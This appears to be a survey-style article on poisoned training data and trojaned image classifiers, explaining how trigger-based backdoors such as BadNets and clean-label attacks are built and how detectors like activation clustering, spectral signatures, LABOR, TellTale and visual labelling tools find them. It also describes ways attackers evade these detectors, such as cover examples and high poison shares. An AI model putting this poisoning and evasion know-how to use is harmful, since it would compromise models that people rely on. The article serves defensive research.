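# Finding poisoned training data and trojaned models: visual tools, explanation methods and the TrojAI benchmark

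## Poisoned training data, trojaned models and the inspector's tasks

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. The attacker alters some of the training examples or adds new ones, so that the trained model misbehaves in a way the attacker chose. According to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025), the first known case dates from 2006 and targeted a program that wrote detection signatures for computer worms. Some poisoning lowers a model's overall accuracy, which its owner can see. A trojan, also called a backdoor, is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. It is harder to notice because the model works as it should when the trigger is absent.

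Some researchers look for trojans by examining the training data for planted examples. Others try to judge whether a finished model, often from a source they cannot check, contains a trojan. The US government's TrojAI programme built thousands of clean and trojaned models to test methods for this second task. Both tasks depend on how a model learns.

### How a few examples plant a trojan

A classifier sorts inputs into classes. A traffic-sign classifier, for example, takes a photograph and returns a probability for each kind of sign, and its answer is the kind with the highest probability. A neural network calculates these probabilities through a series of layers, each made up of many units. Each unit multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by a set of weights, adds up the results and a constant, and applies a fixed non-linear function to the sum. For a whole layer, this is aᵢ = φ(wᵢaᵢ₋₁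 + bᵢ), where aᵢ is the layer's output, wᵢ its weights, bᵢ its constants and φ the function. The input image is a₀.

During training, a program compares the network's output on each labelled example with the label, measures the mismatch with a number called the loss, and adjusts the weights to reduce the total loss. It repeats this many times. It never checks whether the labels are correct, and the network can learn to use any feature that helps reproduce them.

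*Trojan Detection Evaluation* (Majurski, Juba and colleagues, 2020) describes how an attacker can add a few stop signs with yellow squares on them to the training data, each labelled "speed limit sign". The ordinary stop signs are still labelled "stop", so the classifier can't learn that a red octagon alone means a speed limit. The yellow square distinguishes the mislabelled signs. Weights that respond to the square and override the octagon reduce the loss on those few images and barely raise it on the rest, so training tends to produce them. The classifier then labels stop signs with yellow squares as speed limit signs, and "speed limit" is the trojan's target class.

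Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) introduced the idea in *BadNets*, using 8,612 photographs of US traffic signs. They pasted a yellow square, the trigger, onto some of the signs, changed their labels and trained the network in the usual way. The network classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. When they photographed a real stop sign near their office with a yellow Post-it note stuck on it, the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

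### Why accuracy testing misses it

Gu and colleagues gave no poison rate for the traffic signs, but *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) gives the counts for a similar attack on German signs. The clean training set held 26,640 images in 43 classes. The researchers took 30 images from each of twelve classes that call for caution, including stop and yield signs, put a yellow square on each image, and labelled all 360 as 120 km/h speed limits. The poison rate is the share of all training examples that are poisoned, here 360 out of 27,000, or about 1.3%. The poisoned stop signs make up about 0.1% of the data.

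An owner would normally test the classifier on images kept out of training. On 12,630 clean test images, a network trained on clean data was right 98.7% of the time and the trojaned one 98.1%, a difference of about 76 images. The owner has no network trained on clean data to compare with and sees only the 98.1%, which looks very good.

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test images from other classes that the model assigns to the target class once the trigger has been added. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) writes it as Pr[f(T(x)) = t | y ≠ t], where f is the model, T adds the trigger to an image x, y is the image's true class and t is the target class. For the German signs, the ASR was 87.8%. Clean accuracy puts no limit on the ASR, because the clean test images contain no yellow squares to activate the extra rule. A larger clean test set would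 not help detect the trojan. Even if ten stop signs with yellow squares had been among the 12,630 images, the trojan would have caused about nine more errors, lowering accuracy by 0.07 of a percentage point.

Papers define attack success rate (ASR) differently, so their figures are not always comparable. *Fine-Pruning* (2018) repeats an attack on US traffic signs in which any wrong answer counts as success. It defines ASR for this attack as one minus the ratio of accuracy on triggered images to accuracy on clean images.

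Accuracy for each class gives the tester slightly more evidence. In the *BadNets* experiment, the yellow square trigger reduced average accuracy only from 90.0% to 89.3%, but accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 82.9%. Speed-limit accuracy also fell with the other two triggers tested, pictures of a bomb and a flower, even though average accuracy rose slightly with the flower, to 90.2%. However, a tester who did not know that 88.3% was normal for speed-limit signs would have had little reason for suspicion.

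*Just Rotate it* (2022) shows that far fewer examples can be enough. Its trigger is the angle of the sign, so no sticker is needed. With four stop signs rotated by 45 degrees and labelled "speed limit 20" in a training set of 39,211 images, the model misclassified about 69% of stop signs rotated that way. With about twenty such images, the attack success rate (ASR) was 90%. Accuracy on clean images hardly changed in either case. The attack depends on the trigger being unusual. At a poison rate of 0.025%, randomly rotating training images by up to 45 degrees, a common way to augment a dataset, reduced the ASR of the 45-degree trigger from 79% to zero, but a 90-degree trigger still worked 94% of the time.

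Simpler kinds of model have the same weakness. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) tests attacks on methods such as logistic regression and random forests, using pictures of handwritten digits and of clothing. The attack success rate was at least 96.7% in every condition, while clean accuracy on the digits changed by at most 1.15 percentage points.

### Wrong labels and right labels

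Anyone who looks at a stop sign labelled "speed limit" can see that the label is wrong. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) calls attacks that use such labels dirty-label. In clean-label poisoning, every altered example keeps a label that looks correct. The attacker would add the yellow square to genuine speed-limit signs and leave their labels unchanged.

Simply adding a trigger to correctly labelled pictures mostly fails. Turner and colleagues tried it on ordinary photographs, and even at 25% poisoning the attack success rate exceeded 50% for only one class. The network can already recognise the pictures from their content, so it doesn't need to rely on the trigger. They therefore made the pictures harder to recognise before adding the trigger. They either used an image-generating model to blend each picture slightly towards another class, or added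 a small distortion calculated to confuse a separate classifier. The pictures still look correctly labelled to a person, but the trigger is now easier for the network to learn than the content.

Clean-label attacks usually need more poisoned examples, as NIST notes, but they suit an attacker who can't control the labels. For example, people can submit files to a malware database, where antivirus software labels them. In *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026), two clean-label attacks reached an ASR of only 48% and 2% with a tenth of the target class poisoned, and the main experiments poisoned half the class. These poison rates are shares of one class, so in a dataset with ten equal classes, poisoning half of one class poisons 5% of the whole dataset. *Detecting Backdoor Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Heatmap Clustering* (2022) also measures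 the poison rate within the attacked class.

### Who the attacker is

Any claim about detection depends on a threat model, the assumptions about what the attacker can see and change. The weaker attacker is an outsider who contributes data but has no control over training. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that most studies assume poison rates of 5% or less because this attacker has to avoid the model builder's attention. A malicious model builder doesn't have that limit and can poison as much of the data as the attack requires. Gu and colleagues had this second case in mind, where a customer pays someone else to train a network, or downloads one, and accepts it if it is accurate enough on the customer's own test data.

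A builder can also change the model directly, without poisoning the data. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of the TrojAI programme, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) distinguish data poisoning from tampering with a model's weights and from changes to its architecture, the layout of its layers and functions. The *BadNets* experiments included weight tampering. The researchers first retrained their trojaned US network on Swedish signs, as a customer might, and the trojan partly survived. Accuracy was 74.9% on clean signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger. They then returned to the original US network, multiplied by 20 the weights leading into the units that responded to the trigger, and repeated the retraining. Accuracy fell to 68.3% on clean signs and 45.1% on signs with the trigger.

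So a clean dataset does not show that a model is free of trojans. Poisoned examples don't prove that a trojan works either, since four stop signs turned by 15 degrees gave an attack success rate of only 15%.

### What the inspector has to work with

An inspector who has the training data can look for examples that someone has tampered with. This is the most useful thing to find out, because the owner can then delete the bad examples and retrain the model. For the German signs, the detection method in *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* caught 99.7% of the poisoned images, with a false-positive rate of 4.8%. After retraining without the flagged images, the ASR was zero and clean accuracy was 98.6%. According to NIST, this kind of cleaning works better when the attacker has poisoned a relatively large share of the data. An attacker who poisons less data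 is less likely to be noticed, but the attack is somewhat less successful.

Often the inspector has only the model, without the training data. Organisations take models from vendors and public repositories, or adapt one that somebody else trained, and Reese and colleagues give this as the reason TrojAI concentrated on finished models. The inspector can ask whether the model contains a trojan, and perhaps what the trigger and the target class are, but cannot identify which training examples were to blame. The inspector is not given the trigger either, and the number of possible triggers is enormous.

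Sometimes the trojan has already been triggered. For example, a car's log may show that its software misread a stop sign as a 120 km/h speed limit. The inspector then has a real input that causes the error and, if the training data still exist, can look for the training examples that caused it. This is called data attribution, or "poison forensics" when used after an attack. The inspector may also have to determine whether there was an attacker at all, since models can learn trigger-like weaknesses from ordinary data.

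Much of this work is interactive debugging, in which an algorithm proposes suspects, a person checks them, and the person's corrections go back into the data or the algorithm before the next round. Turner and colleagues illustrate the first two steps. They trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images and ran it over a training set of 50,000, of which 100 were poisoned with wrong labels. They then inspected the images whose labels fitted the classifier's predictions worst. The top 300 contained about 20 poisoned images, while 300 random images would contain fewer than one on average. The roughly 80 that remained may be enough to implant a trojan. In an interactive tool, a person would use the 20 already found to guide the next search, for example by looking for a corner pattern that appeared on several of them.

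### Activations, projections and saliency maps

Inspectors need some view of what happens inside the network, such as its activations, the numbers its internal units produce for a given input. A trojaned classifier gives the same answer for a stop sign with a yellow square and a genuine speed-limit sign, but for different reasons, and the activations can reveal the difference. In one of their trojaned traffic-sign networks, Gu and colleagues found three groups of units in a late layer that became active only when the trigger was present. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018) applies this idea to handwritten digits with 10% of the data poisoned. Grouping the images by their activations separated poisoned from clean almost perfectly, while grouping them by their raw pixels was right only 58.6% of the time, which is worse than calling every image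 clean.

A single layer can produce thousands of activations for each image, too many to draw. A two-dimensional projection reduces them to two numbers, so each image becomes a dot on a chart. Principal component analysis, a common method, picks the directions in which the activations vary most; other methods are designed to keep similar images close together. On a chart of images labelled "speed limit", the stop signs with yellow squares may form a separate cluster. But clean images can also form a separate cluster, as photographs taken at night might. A projection also loses information. In *Check Your Other Door! Creating Backdoor Attacks in the Frequency Domain* (2021), poisoned and clean images did not separate in either two or three principal components at a poison rate of 0.4%.

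A saliency map shows which parts of an input mattered most to a prediction. A typical method calculates how much the score of the predicted class would change if each pixel changed slightly, and colours the pixels accordingly. If a classifier mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit, and the map is bright over the yellow square but mostly dark over the word "STOP", there are good grounds for suspicion. *Detecting Backdoor Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Heatmap Clustering* automates the comparison by grouping training images by their maps. The method needs an image that contains the trigger, because a trojaned classifier's map of a clean stop sign may look normal. An inspector who has only the model must first find such an image.

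## Ranking training examples so that people can check the likeliest first

A person who spends two seconds on each image needs about 28 hours to look through CIFAR-10, a standard research dataset with 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. *DataPerf* (Mazumder, Banbury and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of Open Images V6, which has 59 million image-level labels. Checking those at the same speed would take about 16 working years. The person would also have to stay alert throughout, because only one in several hundred images may be poisoned. In practice, a program has to sort the examples by how suspicious they are, so that people can start with the most suspicious and stop when the remaining examples no longer look suspicious.

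The program isn't given the trigger, so it has to rank examples by some side effect that poisoned examples have and clean ones mostly lack. An attacker who knows which side effect the program uses can try to avoid it.

### Scoring a ranking

DataPerf is a set of public contests about improving datasets, and one of them measures how much checking a ranking saves. Contestants receive training images in two classes, some with wrong labels, and a separate validation set with correct labels. They submit the order in which a person should check the training images. The benchmark then simulates this checking by correcting the labels one at a time in that order and training a new classifier after each correction. It stops when the classifier reaches 95% of the accuracy that fully corrected data would give. The score is the share of the training set checked by then, so a lower score is better.

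The organisers published three baselines for contestants to beat. Random order required checking 51.75% of the images, and storage order required checking 53.50%. Ranking the images with DataScope, a program that estimates how much each example contributes to accuracy, reduced this to 15.54%.

This score has to be changed to work for trojans. DataPerf's wrong labels were random flips and machine errors, which lower accuracy. The trojaned classifier for German traffic signs was almost as accurate as a clean one, so it would pass the 95% mark before anyone had checked an image. For a trojan, the useful figure is the share of the data that a person must check to find nearly all the poisoned examples. Few papers report this figure directly, but most give the share of poisoned examples found and the share of clean examples wrongly flagged, from which readers can calculate it. Others give the ROC-AUC,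 which here is the probability that a random poisoned example ranks above a random clean one. A ranking no better than chance scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1.

### Activation clustering

In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018), Chen, Carvalho and colleagues use the difference between poisoned and clean activations to search the training data in five steps:

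1. Train a network on the untrusted data.
2. Run every training example through the network and record the activations of its last hidden layer.
3. Take one class at a time and reduce each example's activations to ten numbers.
4. Split the class into two clusters with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each example to the nearer of two centres and moves the centres until the clusters settle.
5. Decide whether either cluster is poisoned.

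The last step matters because k-means always returns two clusters, even for a clean class. Chen and colleagues tried three ways of deciding whether a class was poisoned. They used ten classes of digits, traffic signs and film reviews, each with and without poison.

The quickest check is to compare the sizes of the clusters. Clean classes split fairly evenly, no more unevenly than 70 to 30, while a poisoned class usually split into a large cluster of clean examples and a small one of poisoned examples. The silhouette score measures how well two clusters fit the data. Seven of the ten poisoned classes scored at least 0.15 and no clean class scored above 0.11, but the class of warning signs scored 0.09 both with and without poison.

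The most reliable test, which takes longer, is to remove the suspect cluster, train a new network on the remaining data, and use it to classify the removed examples. Let l be the number that receive the label they had in the training data, and p the number that fall into the most common other class. If l/p is below 1, the cluster counts as poisoned. For example, if an attacker labelled stop signs "speed limit", the new network should classify most of them as stop signs, which makes l very small. The ratio was at most 0.13 for the poisoned clusters and at least 3.54 for the clean ones.

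A person can then judge the whole cluster from a few examples or a page of thumbnails. In the film reviews, the attacker had added the trigger word "travelerthehorse" to positive reviews and labelled them negative. The smaller cluster held 479 reviews and the larger one 4,798. The smaller cluster's most typical words included the trigger, "good" and "fun", and the last two are unusual in negative reviews.

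Activation clustering assumes that the poisoned examples come from another class, are a minority of the class they were put into, and are numerous enough to form a cluster. Clean-label poisoning breaks the first assumption. The researchers did little to test the third in 2018. On traffic signs, they poisoned 15% and 33% of a class because they could not get the trojan to work with 10% or less.

### Spectral signatures

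Clustering only sorts a class into two groups. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, gave every example a score, which makes a true ranking possible. Their method also trains a network on the untrusted data and takes one class at a time. Let R(xᵢ) be the activations of a late layer for example xᵢ, and R̂ the average over the class. Subtracting R̂ from each example's activations gives a table of centred activations. The top singular vector of this table, v, is the direction in which the class varies most. The outlier score is

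τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̂) · v)²

In words, the score is the squared distance of an example from the class average, measured only along v.

Poisoned examples should score high because the trigger predicts the label so well. Training strengthens the network's response to the trigger, which moves the poisoned examples away from the clean ones and stretches the class in that direction. When the researchers added poisoned cars to the cat class of CIFAR-10, the largest singular value, which measures this stretch, rose from 1,017 to 1,884, while the second largest rose only from 892 to 1,031. The same method failed on raw pixels because the trigger is too small a part of the picture.

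The inspector chooses an upper limit, ε, on the number of poisoned examples. The procedure removes the 1.5ε examples with the highest scores and trains a new network on the rest. Suppose a class has 5,000 images, of which at most 250 are poisoned. The procedure removes 375, so at least 125 clean images are lost even if the ranking is perfect. Because the inspector doesn't know which class the attacker chose, the procedure removes 375 images from each of the ten classes, or 3,750 in total. If only one class was poisoned, at least 3,500 of these are clean. A person could check the 3,750 images, 7.5% of the dataset, and put the clean ones back.

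With 250 poisoned images, the trojan worked on more than 90% of test images with the trigger. After removal and retraining, the error rate on such images was often within one percentage point of the rate for a network trained on clean data.

Tran and colleagues also proved that the ranking separates clean from poisoned examples if the two groups' averages are far enough apart. Let ε now be the poisoned share of the class, which must be below one half, and let σ² be an upper limit on the variance of each group in any direction. Separation is guaranteed if the squared distance between the averages is at least 6σ²/ε, which is a distance of about 11σ for a poisoned share of 5% and about 24σ for 1%. The ranking can succeed with smaller gaps, and the researchers did not try to find the best constant, but the formula shows why a small number of poisoned examples is harder to find.

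The method therefore needs a reasonable guess at how much of the data is poisoned, and the poisoned examples must be separable from the clean ones. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes a clean-label attack that violates the second requirement, because its poisoned images lie among the clean ones in the network's activations. The researchers told the detector which class they had poisoned and let it flag 135 images, although only 100 were poisoned. It still found none of the 100 for most pairs of classes, and almost half in its best case.

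Finding even small amounts of poison matters. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) tested attacks on models that process program code, and all of them reached an attack success rate (ASR) of 100%, even with 1% of the data poisoned.

### How the 2018 methods compare today

Researchers still use both methods as standard baselines. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging* (Tamang, 2026) compared them on chest X-rays and CIFAR-10. The trigger was a white square of three by three pixels, and each result is an average over five training runs.

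| Dataset | Poison rate | ASR | Poisoned images found by clustering | ROC-AUC of spectral score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 1% | 98.9% | 99.6% | 0.986 |
| Chest X-rays | 5% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 0.940 |
| Chest X-rays | 10% | 100% | 99.5% | 0.894 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 91.7% | 91.6% | 0.934 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 96.5% | 96.0% | 0.811 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 97.2% | 0% | 0.545 |

The poison in the last row was harder to find, even though there was more of it, because it made up half of one class. The poison rate is a share of the whole dataset. Ten per cent of CIFAR-10 is 5,000 images, and the attacker moved all of them into a class that already had 5,000.

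Tamang set the clustering program to ignore any cluster holding more than 35% of its class, to avoid false alarms on clean classes. The program flagged nothing when the two clusters were about equal in size, which fits this setting because both would exceed the limit.

The spectral score fails for a different reason, which is that the class average moves toward the poisoned group as that group's share grows. If a share ε of the class is poisoned and the two groups' averages are a distance D apart, the clean group lies εD from the overall average and the poisoned group (1 − ε)D. At a poison rate of 1%, about 9% of the target class is poisoned, and the poisoned group lies ten times as far out as the clean one. At 5%, a third of the class is poisoned and the poisoned group lies only twice as far out. When half the class is poisoned, the groups are equally far out and differ only in which side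 of the average they lie on, and squaring the projection removes that difference.

An owner would probably notice a class twice as large as the others, so this is not an attractive attack. But it shows that a detector's settings can make it miss a trojan that works 97% of the time. Tamang also averaged the two methods' results into one score. The combined score ranked poisoned images better than the spectral score alone in five of the six conditions. In the sixth, both scores had a ROC-AUC of 0.545.

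Clustering also flagged images in unpoisoned data. In two of the five CIFAR-10 runs, it flagged 1,731 and 1,499 images. It flagged none in the other three runs, and none of the 4,708 X-rays in any run.

Some attackers deliberately remove the separation that both methods need. *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that adds "cover" examples, which contain the trigger but keep their correct labels. These examples weaken the link between the trigger and the target class, so the activations of poisoned and clean examples overlap. The attack had already evaded both 2018 methods.

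Yuan et al. (2025), in *Activation Gradient Based Poisoned Sample Detection Against Backdoor Attacks*, address the same weakness, that a trojaned network often produces similar activations for poisoned and clean examples of the target class. They use gradients instead, which describe how the network's output would change if the activations changed slightly. Their method measures how widely the gradient directions spread in each class, uses the differences to identify the target class, and then filters the examples in that class. In their tests, it detected poisoned examples better than the activation-based methods did.

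### Starting from a few trusted examples

Clustering and spectral scores use only the untrusted data. An inspector can often also have an expert verify a few examples, though too few to train a model on. *Training Set Debugging Using Trusted Items* (Zhang, Zhu and Wright, 2018) uses these trusted examples to find wrong labels in the rest of the data. Its program, DUTI, looks for the smallest set of label changes that would make a retrained model classify the trusted examples correctly and agree with the changed labels on the training set. DUTI then flags the examples whose labels changed as suspect.

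This is a two-level optimisation problem. The outer level chooses the labels, and the inner level trains a model on them. Trying every labelling is impossible, because 400 images in ten classes can be labelled in 10⁴⁰⁰ ways, and each would need its own trained model.

Zhang and colleagues therefore let labels change by degrees. Each training example i divides a total weight of 1 among the classes, and δᵢ(j) is the weight it gives to class j. The program chooses these weights to minimise

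(1/m) Σᵢ cᵢ ℓ(x̃ᵢ, ỹᵢ, θ) + (1/n) Σᵢ Σⱼ δᵢ(j) ℓ(xᵢ, j, θ) + (γ/n) Σᵢ (1 − δᵢ(yᵢ))

where θ, the model's parameters, must be the values that minimise the ordinary training objective

(1/n) Σᵢ Σⱼ δᵢ(j) ℓ(xᵢ, j, θ) + λΩ(θ)

Here ℓ is the loss. The first term is the loss on the m trusted examples x̃ᵢ with labels ỹᵢ, weighted by the expert's confidence cᵢ. The second is the loss on the n training examples with their new labels. The third penalizes moving weight away from an original label yᵢ, in proportion to γ. In the training objective, λΩ(θ) penalizes extreme parameters.

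The method requires a training objective with a single minimum. The gradient is zero at that minimum, so the program can replace the inner training problem with an equation. It can then calculate how the model would change if any label changed slightly, and improve all the labels together by gradient steps.

The program ranks examples by repeatedly lowering γ, the penalty for changing labels. It starts with γ just low enough for some label to change, then halves it at each step. It flags an example when most of that example's weight has moved to a new class, and stops once it has flagged more examples than the expert is willing to check. Examples flagged earlier rank higher, and the new class is also a suggested correction.

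To imitate an annotator with poor eyesight, the researchers labelled 400 handwritten digits from blurred copies, which produced 133 wrong labels. With 160 trusted digits, DUTI had suggested the right correction for more than half of the 133 by the time it had flagged 200 images. This is a modest result for finding errors, because 200 images picked at random would include about 67 of the wrong labels. But a person checking at random would have to supply every correction, and the count leaves out errors that DUTI flagged with the wrong correction. DUTI also did better than three alternatives, including influence functions, a data attribution method, on loan and income records whose errors followed a systematic bias.

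DUTI is seriously limited as a trojan detector because it needs a trusted example that reveals the fault. A trojaned classifier already labels an ordinary stop sign correctly, so a trusted stop sign won't lead DUTI to change any labels. The inspector would need a trusted stop sign with the yellow square on it. Even then, DUTI can't detect clean-label poisoning, because there are no wrong labels to correct. The need for a single minimum also rules out ordinary deep networks, and the experiments used simpler models.

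A model can also misclassify a trusted example when every training label is right. The model may be too simple for the true pattern, too flexible for noisy data, or trained on too little data near the trusted example. Zhang and colleagues found that in all three cases, every label DUTI flagged was correct.

### Asking people to name groups

*Just a little human intelligence feedback!* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2025) presents LABOR, a way to use human knowledge with less effort. LABOR trains an ordinary classifier on the labelled data and separately groups the same examples by content, without using the labels. A person looks at a few examples from each group and names it. The program then flags every example whose group name differs from the classifier's answer. For example, a stop sign with a yellow square should be grouped with other stop signs, but the trojaned classifier labels it a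 speed limit sign.

The person doesn't need to see many examples. If each example in a group has a probability p of belonging to the class that the group mostly contains, the probability that a majority of n random examples gives the right name is

P = Σₖ C(n, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k examples from n. With p = 0.8 and 15 examples, this is 99.6%. Naming ten groups would take about 150 looks.

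Because its grouping is imperfect, LABOR also removes many clean images. On CIFAR-10 with 1% of the images poisoned, it grouped 82.5% of images correctly and removed 5,253, although only 500 were poisoned. Retraining on the rest reduced the attack success rate from 99.67% to 11.70% and clean accuracy only from 93.01% to 92.70%, so losing the clean images did little harm. But a person checking every removed image would have to look at 10.5% of the dataset. On a harder set of 100,000 photographs in 200 classes, LABOR grouped only 70% of images correctly and removed 28,579.

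LABOR works with any trigger that leaves the main content recognisable, but it assumes that poisoned examples have wrong labels. A clean-label poisoned example belongs in the group that matches its label, so LABOR has no disagreement to detect. Luo and colleagues suggest pairing LABOR with another detector for such attacks.

### Ranking by behaviour during training

An example's loss changes during training, and a program can record it after every epoch, or pass through the data. A trigger can make poisoned examples easy to learn, which gives them a low loss. Gao and colleagues found this pattern when the trigger worked on any image. When it worked only on images of one class, the poisoned examples often had a higher loss than clean ones, and with Narcissus, a clean-label attack, they always did. Sorting examples from lowest loss to highest would therefore put some kinds of poison at the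 bottom of the list.

Their method, TellTale, uses the whole pattern of ups and downs instead. It has four steps:

1. Discard the losses from before training levelled off, because the two kinds of example differ more afterwards.
2. Compress each example's remaining losses with a small neural network, to reduce noise.
3. Apply a Fourier transform, which describes a series of numbers as a sum of regular waves.
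4. Group the results with DBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense groups and outliers without a fixed number of groups.

Each of TellTale's steps makes it more accurate. Without the Fourier transform, the share of poisoned examples it found in one test fell to 83.3%, and it wrongly flagged 40.1% of the clean ones. With k-means in place of DBSCAN, it flagged about half of a clean dataset.

Gao and colleagues state that TellTale found at least 95.52% of poisoned examples in every evaluation and flagged at most 0.61% of clean ones, but some of their detailed results are slightly worse. TellTale found 94.65% of poisoned examples in a set of spoken digits and 95.44% in a set of short questions. Against the attack with cover examples, it found 95.33% and wrongly flagged 1.97% of clean images. These are still good results, and they cover images, sound and text, as well as a model that estimates a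 person's age.

The paper also compares TellTale with ASSET and CT, two detectors from 2023. Unlike TellTale, both need some clean data to start from.

| Test on CIFAR-10 | ASSET: found / false alarms | CT: found / false alarms | TellTale: found / false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus, clean-label | 90.72% / 1.46% | 12.00% / 8.31% | 95.52% / 0.61% |
| Trigger works on one class only | 73.38% / 37.52% | 96.80% / 2.35% | 97.55% / 0.45% |
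| Cover examples | 65.34% / 24.61% | 93.45% / 4.90% | 95.33% / 1.97% |
| No poison | – / 37.02% | – / 6.59% | – / 1.24% |

A low false alarm rate can still leave a person with many clean images to check. The Narcissus attack poisoned 25 of 50,000 images, or 0.05%. TellTale found about 24 of them but also flagged about 300 clean images, so more than nine in ten of the flagged images were clean. Checking them all is still practical, since they make up less than 1% of the dataset. But the poisoned images in this attack have correct labels and a trigger that is hard to see, so the person might mistake them for clean ones.

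Poisoned examples that a detector misses are not always dangerous. With one trigger that slightly warps the picture, TellTale missed 67 poisoned images, but the trojaned network did not assign 40 of them to the target class.

TellTale assumes that the inspector can train a model until its loss levels off, and that poisoned examples then have a different pattern of losses from clean ones. The second assumption held for every attack in the paper. However, the attack with cover examples was designed to make poisoned examples hard to detect from their activations, not from their losses. An attacker who knew about TellTale might try to make the losses of poisoned examples resemble those of clean ones, which would be a harder test.

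*PoisonSpot* (Hailemariam and Eshete, 2025) records how each example changes the model's parameters during training and flags the examples that contribute most to the poisoning. It was designed for clean-label attacks.

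## Examining suspect examples with visual tools

A ranking sets the order in which a person opens the images, but an image can be hard to judge on its own. A yellow square on one stop sign might be an ordinary sticker. Visual tools show a suspect example next to its neighbours, its duplicates or the examples that conflict with it. *Visual Analytics For Machine Learning* (Wang, Liu and Zhang, 2023) surveys 143 papers from 2016 to 2022 that use visualisation to understand or improve machine-learning models. The tools for correcting training data mostly deal with ordinary labelling mistakes, so they need some adapting for use against trojans.

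### A map of the dataset

*Interactive Correction of Mislabeled Training Data* (Xiang, Ye and colleagues, 2019) presents DataDebugger, a tool for datasets with tens of thousands of images. Its main view plots each image as a dot coloured by its label. The positions come from t-SNE, a projection method that tries to keep similar images close together. If the labels are right, each region should have mostly one colour, so a region of mixed colours or a stray dot of a different colour suggests a labelling error.

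Tens of thousands of dots would cover one another, so the chart has several levels. The bottom level holds every image, and each higher level keeps a quarter of the images from the level below. The user starts at the top and selects some dots to see in more detail. The tool then redraws the chart with those images and the ones they represent, keeping the layout as stable as it can so that the user doesn't get lost.

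DataDebugger gives each image i an outlier score, πᵢ = Dᵢ/Nᵢ, where Nᵢ is the number of its neighbours and Dᵢ is the number of those with a different label. Images with high scores are more likely to stay on the chart, whereas random sampling would remove outliers as readily as other images. When the researchers sampled 3,000 of 10,000 handwritten digits, 38% of the outliers were still recognisable as outliers, compared with 25% under random sampling, so a user who never drills down would still miss most of them.

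The user works in rounds:

1. Select a region of the chart, or ask the tool to recommend representative images from it.
2. Look at the pictures in a side panel and correct any wrong labels.
3. Add the checked images to a set of trusted items.
4. Let the tool spread the trusted labels through the dataset, using a faster version of Zhang and colleagues' DUTI.
5. Look at the new chart and the number of changed labels, then start another round or go back to an earlier one.

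In the main case study, a machine-learning expert cleaned a dataset of 37,497 clothing pictures from shopping websites, labelled with 14 classes. Only 61.73% of the labels were right. The expert began with 100 recommended images and found wrong labels on more than a third of them. One image labelled "knitwear" lay among T-shirts, and the expert kept it out of the trusted set because its label might spread to them.

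The first round changed 7,961 labels but increased the number of correct ones by only about 2,800, so many of the changes must have replaced one wrong label with another or a right label with a wrong one. On the new chart, the expert noticed that a group of jackets had been relabeled "down coats". The expert found that the group contained no trusted images, so they checked 25 images there and added them to the trusted set. After four rounds and 306 trusted images, 75.02% of the labels were right, compared with 72.44% when the program chose the same number of images for the expert to check.

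*Classifier-Guided Visual Correction of Noisy Labels for Image Classification Tasks* (2018) describes arranging images in a grid instead of a map. Each cell holds the images that share an assigned label and a classifier prediction, and bars in the cell show how many images it holds and how confident the classifier was. A stop sign labelled "speed limit" would appear in a cell where the label and prediction differ, unless the classifier had learned the wrong label from the same data.

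### Checking an example against another

CINCER, which Teso, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2021) describe in *Interactive Label Cleaning with Example-based Explanations*, works while new data are still arriving. For each new example x with label ỹ, the program finds the label ŷ that the current model thinks most likely and calculates the margin

μ = P(ŷ | x) − P(ỹ | x)

If a picture is labeled "speed limit" but the model gives it a 90% probability of being a stop sign and a 5% probability of being a speed limit sign, the margin is 0.85. In the experiments, the user was asked about any example with a margin of 0.2 or more.

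CINCER shows the user the new example beside a counter-example from the training set. The counter-example has the label that the model predicted, and is the training example whose removal would most shift the model toward the new label. CINCER estimates this effect without retraining. The user can relabel either example or both. If the counter-example's label is correct, the new label is probably wrong. If the counter-example's label is wrong, it may have caused the model to predict the wrong label, and the new label may be correct. An earlier method let users relabel only new examples, so a wrong label that entered the training set stayed there.

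When 20% of the labels were randomly changed, CINCER found about 75% of the wrong ones, while the alternatives found 50%. About 95% of its questions involved at least one wrong label. Teso and colleagues describe no human participants, so these figures measure how well the program chooses its questions. People may answer them less reliably.

A trojan would be harder to catch than random errors, because the poisoned examples are consistent with one another. The first stop sign with a yellow square and the label "speed limit" would conflict with the predictions of a model trained on clean signs. If enough of them got through, the model would learn the trigger, and its predictions would agree with the labels on the rest. The counter-example might still expose the attack later, when a correctly labelled stop sign with a yellow sticker arrived. The trojaned model would predict "speed limit", and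 the counter-example could well be a poisoned sign. Teso and colleagues suggest that systematic errors may need corrections to whole groups of examples. They also warn that a malicious user could poison the data through the tool itself.

Duplicates can be just as revealing. *Symphony* (Bäuerle, Maher and colleagues, 2022) describes a set of linked views that Apple's machine-learning teams can use in a programming notebook or on a web page. One view lists groups of nearly identical examples, found by comparing their activations in a neural network. Others show a projection of the data, or the most and least typical examples. Selecting or filtering examples in one view updates the others.

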